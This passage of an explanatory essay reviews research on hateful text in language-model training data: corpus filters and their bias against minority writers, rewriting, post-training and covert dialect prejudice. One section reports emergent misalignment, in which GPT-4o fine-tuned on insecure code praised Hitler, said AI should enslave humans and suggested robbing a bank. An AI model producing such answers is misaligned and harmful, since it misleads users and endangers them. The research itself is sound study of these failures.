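| Text | Private KakaoTalk messages | Books, news, web pages and Reddit, then mostly curated dialogue | General text, then posts from /pol/ |
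| How it replied | Selected stored human sentences | Composed replies, sometimes from web pages | Composed replies to threads on /pol/ |
| Groups demeaned | Lesbians, trans, Black and disabled people, among others | Jewish people | Black people, Jews and women, among others |
| Could users change the stored text or parameters? | Not immediately, according to the developer | Not during conversations | No |
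| How far the text explains the replies | Fully for slurs; uncertain for phrases such as "I hate them" | Plausible but untested | Largely, though the hateful threads also contributed |

The case for blaming the training text is strongest for GPT-4chan, whose source was also the easiest to avoid. A developer who wants a polite chatbot can exclude /pol/ without reading its posts. Excluding Reddit is a harder choice because it supplies a lot of ordinary conversation along with the abuse. Excluding notorious websites would not have helped with Luda, whose sentences came from people chatting with their partners and friends.

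## Removing hateful text before training, 2021 to 2026

A developer who cannot simply leave out the worst websites can search the corpus for hateful documents and delete them before pretraining. This is appealing because a model cannot imitate documents it was never trained on, whereas further training can undo the restraint that post-training adds.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) conclude that safety work on open models, which anyone can download, has to start with the data. A company that runs its own chatbot can check each reply before the user sees it, but it cannot do this when people download a model and run it themselves.

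Some researchers argue for keeping toxic text and dealing with it later, but most developers filter their training data in some way. Wang, Zhong and colleagues report in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) that developers usually filter for quality first, then remove duplicates, and check for toxicity last.

### By address, by word and by score

A teacher might write on a forum for left-handed people: "My manager says left-handers are clumsy cattle. I've taught sex education for nine years and I'm bloody good at it." She repeats the insult to reject it, so a person sorting the corpus by hand would probably keep her post. Another site might carry a fluent, courteous essay arguing that left-handed people should never hold public office.

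A filter by web address checks whether a site is on a blocklist and ignores the text itself. According to Arnett and colleagues, the makers of the FineWeb corpus and of Llama 3's training data both filtered this way, and a typical blocklist is UT1. Schools use UT1 to control internet access, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that its adult section alone has about 3.7 million records. The left-handers' forum is unlikely to be on such a list, so the teacher's post stays, but the essay probably stays too. Arnett and colleagues point out that blocking sites may reduce pornography without directly targeting other offensive text.

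China's standard for generative AI services reportedly also excludes whole sources, barring developers from using any in which unlawful content exceeds a set share. Such a limit would exclude a small forum full of abuse but could allow a huge site with more abusive pages.

A word-list filter checks a document's text, but only for single words. The best-known example is C4, an English corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers deleted every document containing any word on a public list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list was first used to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Leaving a word out of autocomplete does little harm, but deleting a document because of that word also removes everything else on the page. The list contains slurs but also "sex", so the filter deletes a teacher's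 whole post for containing a listed word and keeps an essay that contains none. The makers of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the model BLOOM, used a milder rule. They removed texts with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam, which would spare the teacher's post.

A classifier scores each document, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the teacher's post scores 0.6, because it contains an insult and a mild swear word, and the essay scores 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 keeps both, and a threshold of 0.5 deletes only the post. A threshold below 0.1 would delete the essay, but also the post and a great many harmless documents. No threshold can delete the essay and keep the post, because the classifier wrongly scores the post higher.

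### What filtering did to the models

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it filtered by Perspective score. C4's creators had already applied their word list to the text in all four versions. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5.

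| Documents the team kept | Share of C4 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total improvement while deleting 15% of the documents. The strictest deleted 78%, and the model trained on the remaining documents still produced toxic text fairly often after a toxic prompt. Checking the output worked better than filtering on these measures. When the model trained on all of C4 wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier picked one, the chances fell to 1%, 5% and 31%.

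Welbl and colleagues then asked people to judge 300 continuations per method, with at least three raters for each. The average human rating fell along with the automatic toxicity score, so filtering made the models less toxic. But after the strongest measures, raters found most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. Among the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mostly have taught a model to avoid mentioning gay people.

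Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. The usual measure is loss, which pretraining minimises. It is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The most strictly filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones. Since e^0.17 ≈ 1.2 and e^0.9 ≈ 2.5, the probability it gave the correct token fell on average by factors of about 1.2 and 2.5 respectively. Filters are more or less meant to make models worse at predicting toxic text, but the decline on the least toxic documents is an unwanted side effect.

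In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger set of experiments, training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They used C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include books, academic papers and computer code. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the word list, so they could test the list separately. They combined three tests of toxic generation into one score. They trained each model further on labelled examples before testing whether it could recognise toxicity. All changes in the table are relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

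| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Delete scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Delete scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Delete scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
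| Delete the *least* toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The models differed only in their training text, so comparing them gives much better evidence that training text causes toxic output than the correlations of earlier years. One of the three generation tests used prompts about gender, race and religion, so it came closest to measuring whether models demean social groups. On that test, the share of highly toxic continuations fell from 3.9% with no filter to 1.2% with the strictest one. On the Pile, the strictest filter kept a similar share of the text (60.1%) but reduced toxic generation by only 31.1%, so the benefit depends on the corpus.

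The loss in recognition of hateful text was fairly small until the last step, and it was mostly on difficult cases. With the strictest filter, accuracy on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups fell from 91.1% to 90.2%, while accuracy on the hardest set of examples, written to fool classifiers, fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. This supports the guess by Zhang's team that reading hateful text helps a model detect it.

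The comparison with the word list probably favors the classifier, because Perspective scores were used both to choose which documents to delete and to grade the results. A threshold of 0.5 also deleted 24% of Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, while Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. The word list had already filtered Welbl and colleagues' copy, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a threshold borrowed from another project will remove a similar amount of text.

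#### Quality filters

Filtering for quality, by contrast, increased toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that rates documents by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Deleting the worst-rated 27% of C4 raised toxic generation by 11.1%, even though the model got better at recognising toxicity and answering questions. Books may be part of the reason, since they were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile but also scored well for quality. Training a model on the Pile without books lowered toxic generation by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%.

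That explanation is incomplete, because deleting the best-rated text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. The increases may also be partly noise. Most of the 11.1% comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the toxic share rose from 3.4% for unfiltered C4 to 4.3%, but the team reports 3.9% for unfiltered C4 on the same test in another set of results. It seems safe to conclude that quality filtering does not remove toxicity, but the evidence that it adds much is weaker.

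### Whose text the filters remove

The main objection to filtering is that it deletes speech by and about the groups it should protect. The problem starts with the people who label examples for the classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. It attributes this to raters' insensitivity to differences in dialect. Classifiers trained on the ratings learned the same association. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets.

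Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech* quotes a Vox report of one study in which leading models were 1.5 times more likely to flag tweets by African Americans and 2.2 times more likely to flag tweets in African American English. Raters who knew more about the author were less likely to call a tweet offensive, so missing context seems to explain part of the bias. A program sorting billions of web pages usually has no information about their authors.

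C4's word list can have a similar effect even without biased raters. Dodge and colleagues examined the documents it excluded and found that lists of this kind also suppress non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents. Deleting such text is a form of erasure, so a filter that reduces demeaning text can cause another representational harm.

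Welbl and colleagues measured how the deletions affected a model. The model trained on all of C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though these had been the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict. It also rose more for tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in the dialect that the researchers associate with white Americans.

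Small losses would not have cleared the filters. Suppose a developer checks a model's output and rejects every passage that mentions women. If the check accepts a share ε of the passages and each passage is n tokens long, Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token cannot rise by more than

−(1/n) log ε.

If a quarter of passages are accepted and each has 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.014, which few people would notice, even though the model would no longer mention women at all. The proof covers checks on output, but the researchers have a similar concern about filtering the corpus.

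Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reached a similar conclusion using both automatic and human evaluation. Detoxified models wrote worse continuations when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. Their example methods steer an already trained model, so Welbl's results are more direct evidence about filtering a corpus. Both teams blame classifiers that have learned to treat a dialect or a group's name as a sign of abuse.

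Filtering may make a model worse at processing African American English but also less likely to produce abusive replies to its speakers. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in the two dialects, Perspective rated the replies to African American English as more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found little difference between the dialects, and their toxicity ratings for replies to African American English fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after the strictest filtering.

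#### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked whether these problems persist in current tools. They ran sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl pages through four corpus filters: C4's word list, a list of slurs and two classifiers. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's messages while it is in use.

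C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. It also flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans. All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of mentions of transgender people and 21.5% of mentions of cisgender people.

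Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages don't show what share of all writing about transgender people a filter would delete. The filters also disagreed. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the sentences about Central Americans. Much of the evidence here against corpus filters concerns one old word list.

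Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence that they would have kept praises a film character, an African American drag queen, as a probable stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. Two students are also a small sample, and the researchers call the exercise a first pass.

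#### When a cleaner corpus is worse for one group

A filter can remove hateful text from a corpus and still raise the hateful share of the remaining text about a particular group. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,490 documents that mentioned left-handed people, or about 34%, came from a hateful forum. Suppose left-handed people wrote 600 of the other 990 documents, and a developer filters the corpus with a word list.

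- The forum's members mostly avoid listed words, so the list removes 20% of their documents and leaves 400.
- Left-handed writers often quote insults or discuss listed subjects, so it removes half of theirs and leaves 300.
- It removes 20 of the remaining 390 documents and leaves 370.

The forum now accounts for 400 of the 1,070 remaining documents, or about 37%. If insults are as common as before within each kind of document, the probability that a model predicts an insult after the group's name rises from about 21% to 23%, even though the developer deleted 100 of the forum's documents.

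In general, let h be the number of hateful documents about the group and g the number of others. If a filter removes a fraction a of the first and b of the second, the hateful share becomes

h(1 − a) ÷ [h(1 − a) + g(1 − b)],

which is higher than before whenever b is greater than a. For that group, the filter then does worse than deleting documents at random. A list of sexual terms could plausibly be that bad for some groups. A reasonably accurate classifier should not be, since it would have to delete harmless documents about the group at a higher rate than hateful ones. None of these studies counted a and b for any real group, so the worst case remains a possibility that developers could check and apparently have not.

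The objection therefore seems strongest against word lists and very strict thresholds. Welbl's team got much of the benefit from a mild classifier filter that removed a small part of the corpus, and developers could reduce the remaining damage with better classifiers.

### Rewriting the text

If deletion removes too much, a developer can try to repair documents instead. Arnett and colleagues had reason to do this when preparing Common Corpus, a collection of books and newspapers mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, because it is full of outdated language about race and sex but too small to throw much away. An existing classifier, built for modern web text, gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

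Researchers had Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 on five scales: race or origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They trained a small classifier, Celadon, on part of the results and released both the classifier, which is about 40 times faster than Llama, and the scored passages. Most previous projects had used word lists or commercial software that outsiders could not inspect, so open tools make it easier to find out whom a filter affects. However, people checked Llama's scores on only about 15 passages.

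A language model rewrites any passage whose five Celadon scores add up to 7 or more. If the scores add up to between 4 and 6, or if the passage scores 3 on one scale and 0 on the others, it stays in the corpus with a warning that explains what is wrong with it. Other passages stay as they are.

A score of 3 means that a text openly promotes hatred or the superiority of one group. Under the rule, an article that does this about a single race, and touches on nothing else, stays in the corpus word for word, because its total is only 3 and a passage has to offend on at least three scales to reach 7. The warning might help a model learn to criticise such an article, but the team did not report training a language model to test this.

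In April 2026 Shao, Wang and colleagues presented a more elaborate rewriting method in *Detoxification for LLM*. A language model receives a hateful text with instructions to rewrite it. A second, smaller model, trained on hate speech, reads along. Wherever the small model gives a token much more probability than the main one does, the program lowers that token's chance of selection. It produces several versions in this way and keeps the one with the highest value of

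λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s,

where t is the version's toxicity score, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The team used λ = 0.5.

They then trained finished models further on the rewritten texts. For the largest version of GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. When they used texts rewritten without the second model's help, it fell only to 48%. For disability, a subject they had left out of the rewritten texts, the chance fell from 40% to 19%. The further training also made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive.

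The results are impressive for correcting a model, but they don't establish that rewriting works in pretraining, because every model had already been trained on its original corpus. Shao and colleagues also did not compare training on the rewritten texts with training on the same amount of ordinary polite writing, which might have helped nearly as much.

The formula can also favor a polite insult over a harmless sentence, which is a problem when the aim is to stop a model from demeaning people. For example, the original sentence might be "Left-handed people are clumsy cattle, and nobody should have to take orders from them." One rewrite might be "Left-handed people lack coordination and are poorly suited to management" (toxicity 0.2, similarity 0.9). Another might be "Some people work better with left-handed tools" (toxicity 0.01, similarity 0.4). The first scores 0.85 and the second about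 0.70, so the program keeps the first. That rewrite is less rude but still contemptuous, because contempt is the meaning of the original sentence and the formula rewards similarity to it.

An experiment with small models gives some support to this worry. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. The corpus includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. Classifiers nonetheless marked 3.12% of its sentences as toxic and 0.55% as hate speech, compared with 0.95% and 0.34% in a reconstruction of the corpus used to train BERT, an older Google model.

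Trhlik and colleagues trained one model on a version of a text collection in which Llama 3.3 had rewritten the toxic sentences, and another on a version with those sentences deleted. They then measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Rewriting reduced this preference surprisingly little, while deletion reduced it significantly but made the model slightly worse at language. As a control, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences. This harmed the model's language ability just as much but did not reduce stereotyping as much, so the toxic sentences must have contributed to it.

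The researchers suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases into the text it rewrote. Another possibility is that Llama kept the stereotypes because it was instructed to preserve the meaning. The models were small relatives of BERT, which fill in missing words and do not hold conversations, and the tests covered only stereotypes. The researchers repeated a different experiment from several random starting points but do not report doing so for this one. It is still one of the few experiments to separate the effect of toxic text from the effect of having less text.

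The organisers of the challenge acted on the finding by releasing a detoxified corpus for the 2026 entrants (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Models trained on the old corpus had produced toxic text and hate speech, which made long exchanges with a larger "teacher" model difficult. The organisers followed Trhlik's procedure but did not specify whether they rewrote the toxic sentences or deleted them. In Trhlik's experiment, only deletion made much difference.

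## Correcting the model after pretraining, 2022 to 2026

Even the strictest filters leave some hateful text in a corpus, and they also delete a lot of harmless writing. Developers therefore rely on post-training to make a chatbot courteous. Post-training works well when people ask the chatbot directly about a social group. It is much less clear whether post-training removes what the model learned from hateful text or only makes the model unlikely to express it.

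### How post-training discourages demeaning replies

Developers usually combine several methods. The simplest is to train the model on courteous example answers, much as it was pretrained on web pages.

With preference comparisons, developers can also make use of answers they want the model to avoid. A rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program called a reward model learns to give each reply a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

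1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If a reward model gives a polite reply a score of 2, and the same reply with a jibe about left-handed people a score of 0, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the polite one is 88%. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

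A developer can also write down principles, such as a rule against belittling people for belonging to a group, and have a language model apply them. The model criticises and rewrites draft replies, or chooses between them, and its revisions and choices become training data. Anthropic published one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A principle can forbid polite contempt as well as slurs, but it reduces polite contempt only if the model applying it can detect it.

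*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its 2022 successor GPT-3.5, which was. The researchers asked each model about African Americans, took the adjectives it associated most strongly with the group, and averaged how favourable people found those adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5.

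OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between those models. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, using two versions of Llama 3 70B that differ only in post-training. It measured how far each version agreed with statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or negative words. The base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time, and the post-trained model 8.1%. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern across 77 models. Given sentence openings such as "We are", nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

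*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of AI in health care, states as background that training on human feedback "effectively suppresses explicit hate speech and overt stereotypes". That seems accurate for widely used chatbots answering plain questions. But it overstates the effect on some small open models, which in another 2026 test still gave toxic responses to more than a third of ToxiGen's statements about minority groups.

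### Removed or suppressed

These methods do not require removing anything a model has learned. Training rewards good replies to the questions in the training set, and the penalty for drifting discourages large changes elsewhere. A model could satisfy both by keeping its association between left-handed people and clumsiness but not writing it when a question is plainly about left-handed people. The association should then reappear in situations the training did not cover, for instance when the question is indirect or when somebody trains the model further.

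*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that gave some evidence for this. In one, researchers overrode the effect of DPO on toxicity by shifting the model's internal representations in one direction. In the other, further training removed much of a model's restraint, even when the people doing it meant no harm. The extra training on step-by-step reasoning that more than doubled the toxicity of open models in 2026 fits the same pattern.

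### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann's team looked for prejudice that would appear without any mention of race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For each adjective x, they averaged

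log [P(x | African American English) ÷ P(x | standard English)]

over the pairs. A positive result means that the model associates the adjective more with people who write in the dialect. The researchers also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently often write about different things too, and the results were similar.

The adjectives came from surveys, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans which traits were typical of various ethnic groups. For GPT-2 and two older Google and Facebook models, the five adjectives most associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five Americans chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Across the 12 model versions in the study, the associations were on average less favourable than those in any of the surveys.

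Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the writers to 84 occupations. The models tended to match users of standard English to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and users of African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, or to music and entertainment. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect users to death, compared with 22.8% of the standard English users. No court works like this, but a company might well let a language model read job applicants' social-media posts, and the demeaning association would then cause an allocative harm.

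Training on human feedback made no clear difference to this prejudice. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the adjectives for African Americans became much more favourable, but the favourability of those for people who wrote in the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between overt and covert prejudice. The gap did grow, but it grew because the overt answers improved, and the covert ones did not get significantly worse.

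Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models with Appalachian English and with text containing errors. They found that neither a general prejudice against dialects nor one against deviations from standard English could explain their results.

The team suggests that the prejudice comes from web corpora, which include parodies of African American English. Developers' filters and raters look for open racism, so they miss subtler contempt. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by varying the training text. Post-training may also add some prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and frequently preferred mainstream English. A chatbot trained on such models' scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

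GPT-4 was the newest model that Hofmann's team tested, but researchers have continued to find the effect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) adapted the method by having models rate the writers of matched tweets on a scale. The bias was stronger when a model rated both versions together than separately.

### Associations that direct questions miss

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between direct and indirect tests. GPT-4 did very well on the standard tests of the time. On one that asked ambiguous questions inviting a stereotype, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information.

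The team then adapted a psychological test of people's unintended associations. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. To score the answer, they took the share of each label's words that fitted the stereotype, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word fits the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1.

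One study tested eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts. It found bias on 19 of them, most strongly for race. The bias was not always negative towards the marginalised group, since the models tended to associate gay people with positive words.

In a second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs, and to assign Ben a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. The odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the model's word-association score. Asking about one person at a time produced much less bias. GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science.

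The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists. This suggests that post-training had made them more likely to refuse questions that look sensitive, and that the word lists did not look sensitive.

Sun and colleagues tested that explanation on Llama 3. On indirect word lists, post-training made the 70B model more biased, raising the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%. In smaller versions of the model, they found that the base model represented "black" and "white" in these lists as possibly meaning race, while the post-trained model represented them mainly as colours. When the researchers replaced the post-trained model's internal activations for the two words with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Post-training seems to have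 left the association in place and added a restraint that operates only when the model represents the subject as race.

If a model treats "black" as a colour, matching it with "horrible" may repeat an old convention about colours and reveal little about how the model portrays Black people. When Sun's team used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model's answers were biased against the Black names only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues also found weaker bias with African names than with the word "black". The ambiguity of "black" probably inflates the word-association scores, but it cannot explain why GPT-4 gave worse jobs to applicants with particular names.

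### Contempt after training on insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported that training on flawed computer code could make a model express open contempt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model praised the Nazis and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to a selection of innocuous questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that the models frequently named Hitler or Stalin when asked about inspiring historical figures, and that training on only 500 different examples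 had little effect.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the controls in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not give malicious answers, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves to cause such answers. Evans suggests that a helpful assistant would be unlikely to give a novice dangerous code without a warning, but a malicious one might. On this account, each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

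*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a remedy based on this idea by training a small base model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive replies from a Reddit debating forum. When the training prompts told the model to be mean or harassing, its later replies scored lower for harassment than with an existing method. Four of the five instructions tested worked. Presumably, training did less to make the model hostile by default because the instructions already accounted for the hostility in the replies.

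#### The "toxic persona"

OpenAI repeated Betley's experiment and looked inside the model for the cause of the result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

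The team used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained it on activity from the model underlying GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and strengthened, one at a time, the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity had risen most. Ten had an especially strong influence on malicious answers. Strengthening the most influential one, which the team called the "toxic persona", could make the original GPT-4o give such answers, and weakening it could reduce them in the badly trained versions.

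Wang and colleagues also undid the effect by training the malicious model on just 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of malicious answers fell to about 0.1%, although some bad behaviour remained on a broader set of tests.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4o learned something in pretraining that post-training did not remove. Code with security flaws contains no praise of Hitler, so the model must have learned to write such praise earlier. Evans reports that base models show the same effect, which points to pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before this kind of narrow training partly predicts how it will answer particular questions afterwards.

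The toxic persona may not have come from hate speech. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) prints some of the passages that activated it most strongly. They include a transcript of a German airman joking in 1941 about firing on a crowd, a fan fiction character's scheming, and a fictional man's boast about a method for seducing women. A hate speech filter might not remove any of the three, and a developer would have good reason to keep the transcript. Nobody has retrained GPT-4o without such passages to see whether the persona would still form.

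The experiments also give little evidence of how often a chatbot demeans a social group. OpenAI's 44 test questions cover subjects such as health, money and power. Its graders counted an answer only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical, so polite contempt for left-handed people would probably not have counted. The malicious answers appeared only after somebody had trained the model on bad examples, which ordinary users cannot do in a conversation.

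### Adding 4chan text on purpose

Although post-training leaves so much in place, Li's team argue against deleting hateful text beforehand. They propose that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct afterwards.

They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, which the team treated as clean, so that none could do worse for lack of ordinary text. To this they added posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, whose share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

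#### Why more toxic text might help

The explanation begins with how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, so that moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less prominent in the output. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

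max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i.

Three directions spread as evenly as possible on the sheet each have an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity overlapped by 0.8 with, say, informality, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also push them 8 units away from informality, making the model more formal as well as less toxic. A less entangled concept is easier to suppress without such side effects.

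The team first tested this in a tiny four-dimensional model that had to learn 12 artificial patterns. When one set of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions were highly entangled. As the researchers added examples, the entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

They could not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B in the same way, so they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activity of each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the version with 25% 4chan text than for the version with none. But the version with 4chan text also had more heads from which the classifiers could recognise toxicity especially well, and the next step depends on those heads.

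#### What happened after correction

The main correction method was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The shift can be weak, medium or strong, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The team also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, training on example answers, and DPO. They had each version continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from the set that Gehman's team built, and used Perspective to score the results from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

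| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% | Gehman's prompts, no 4chan | Gehman's prompts, 10% | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
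| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

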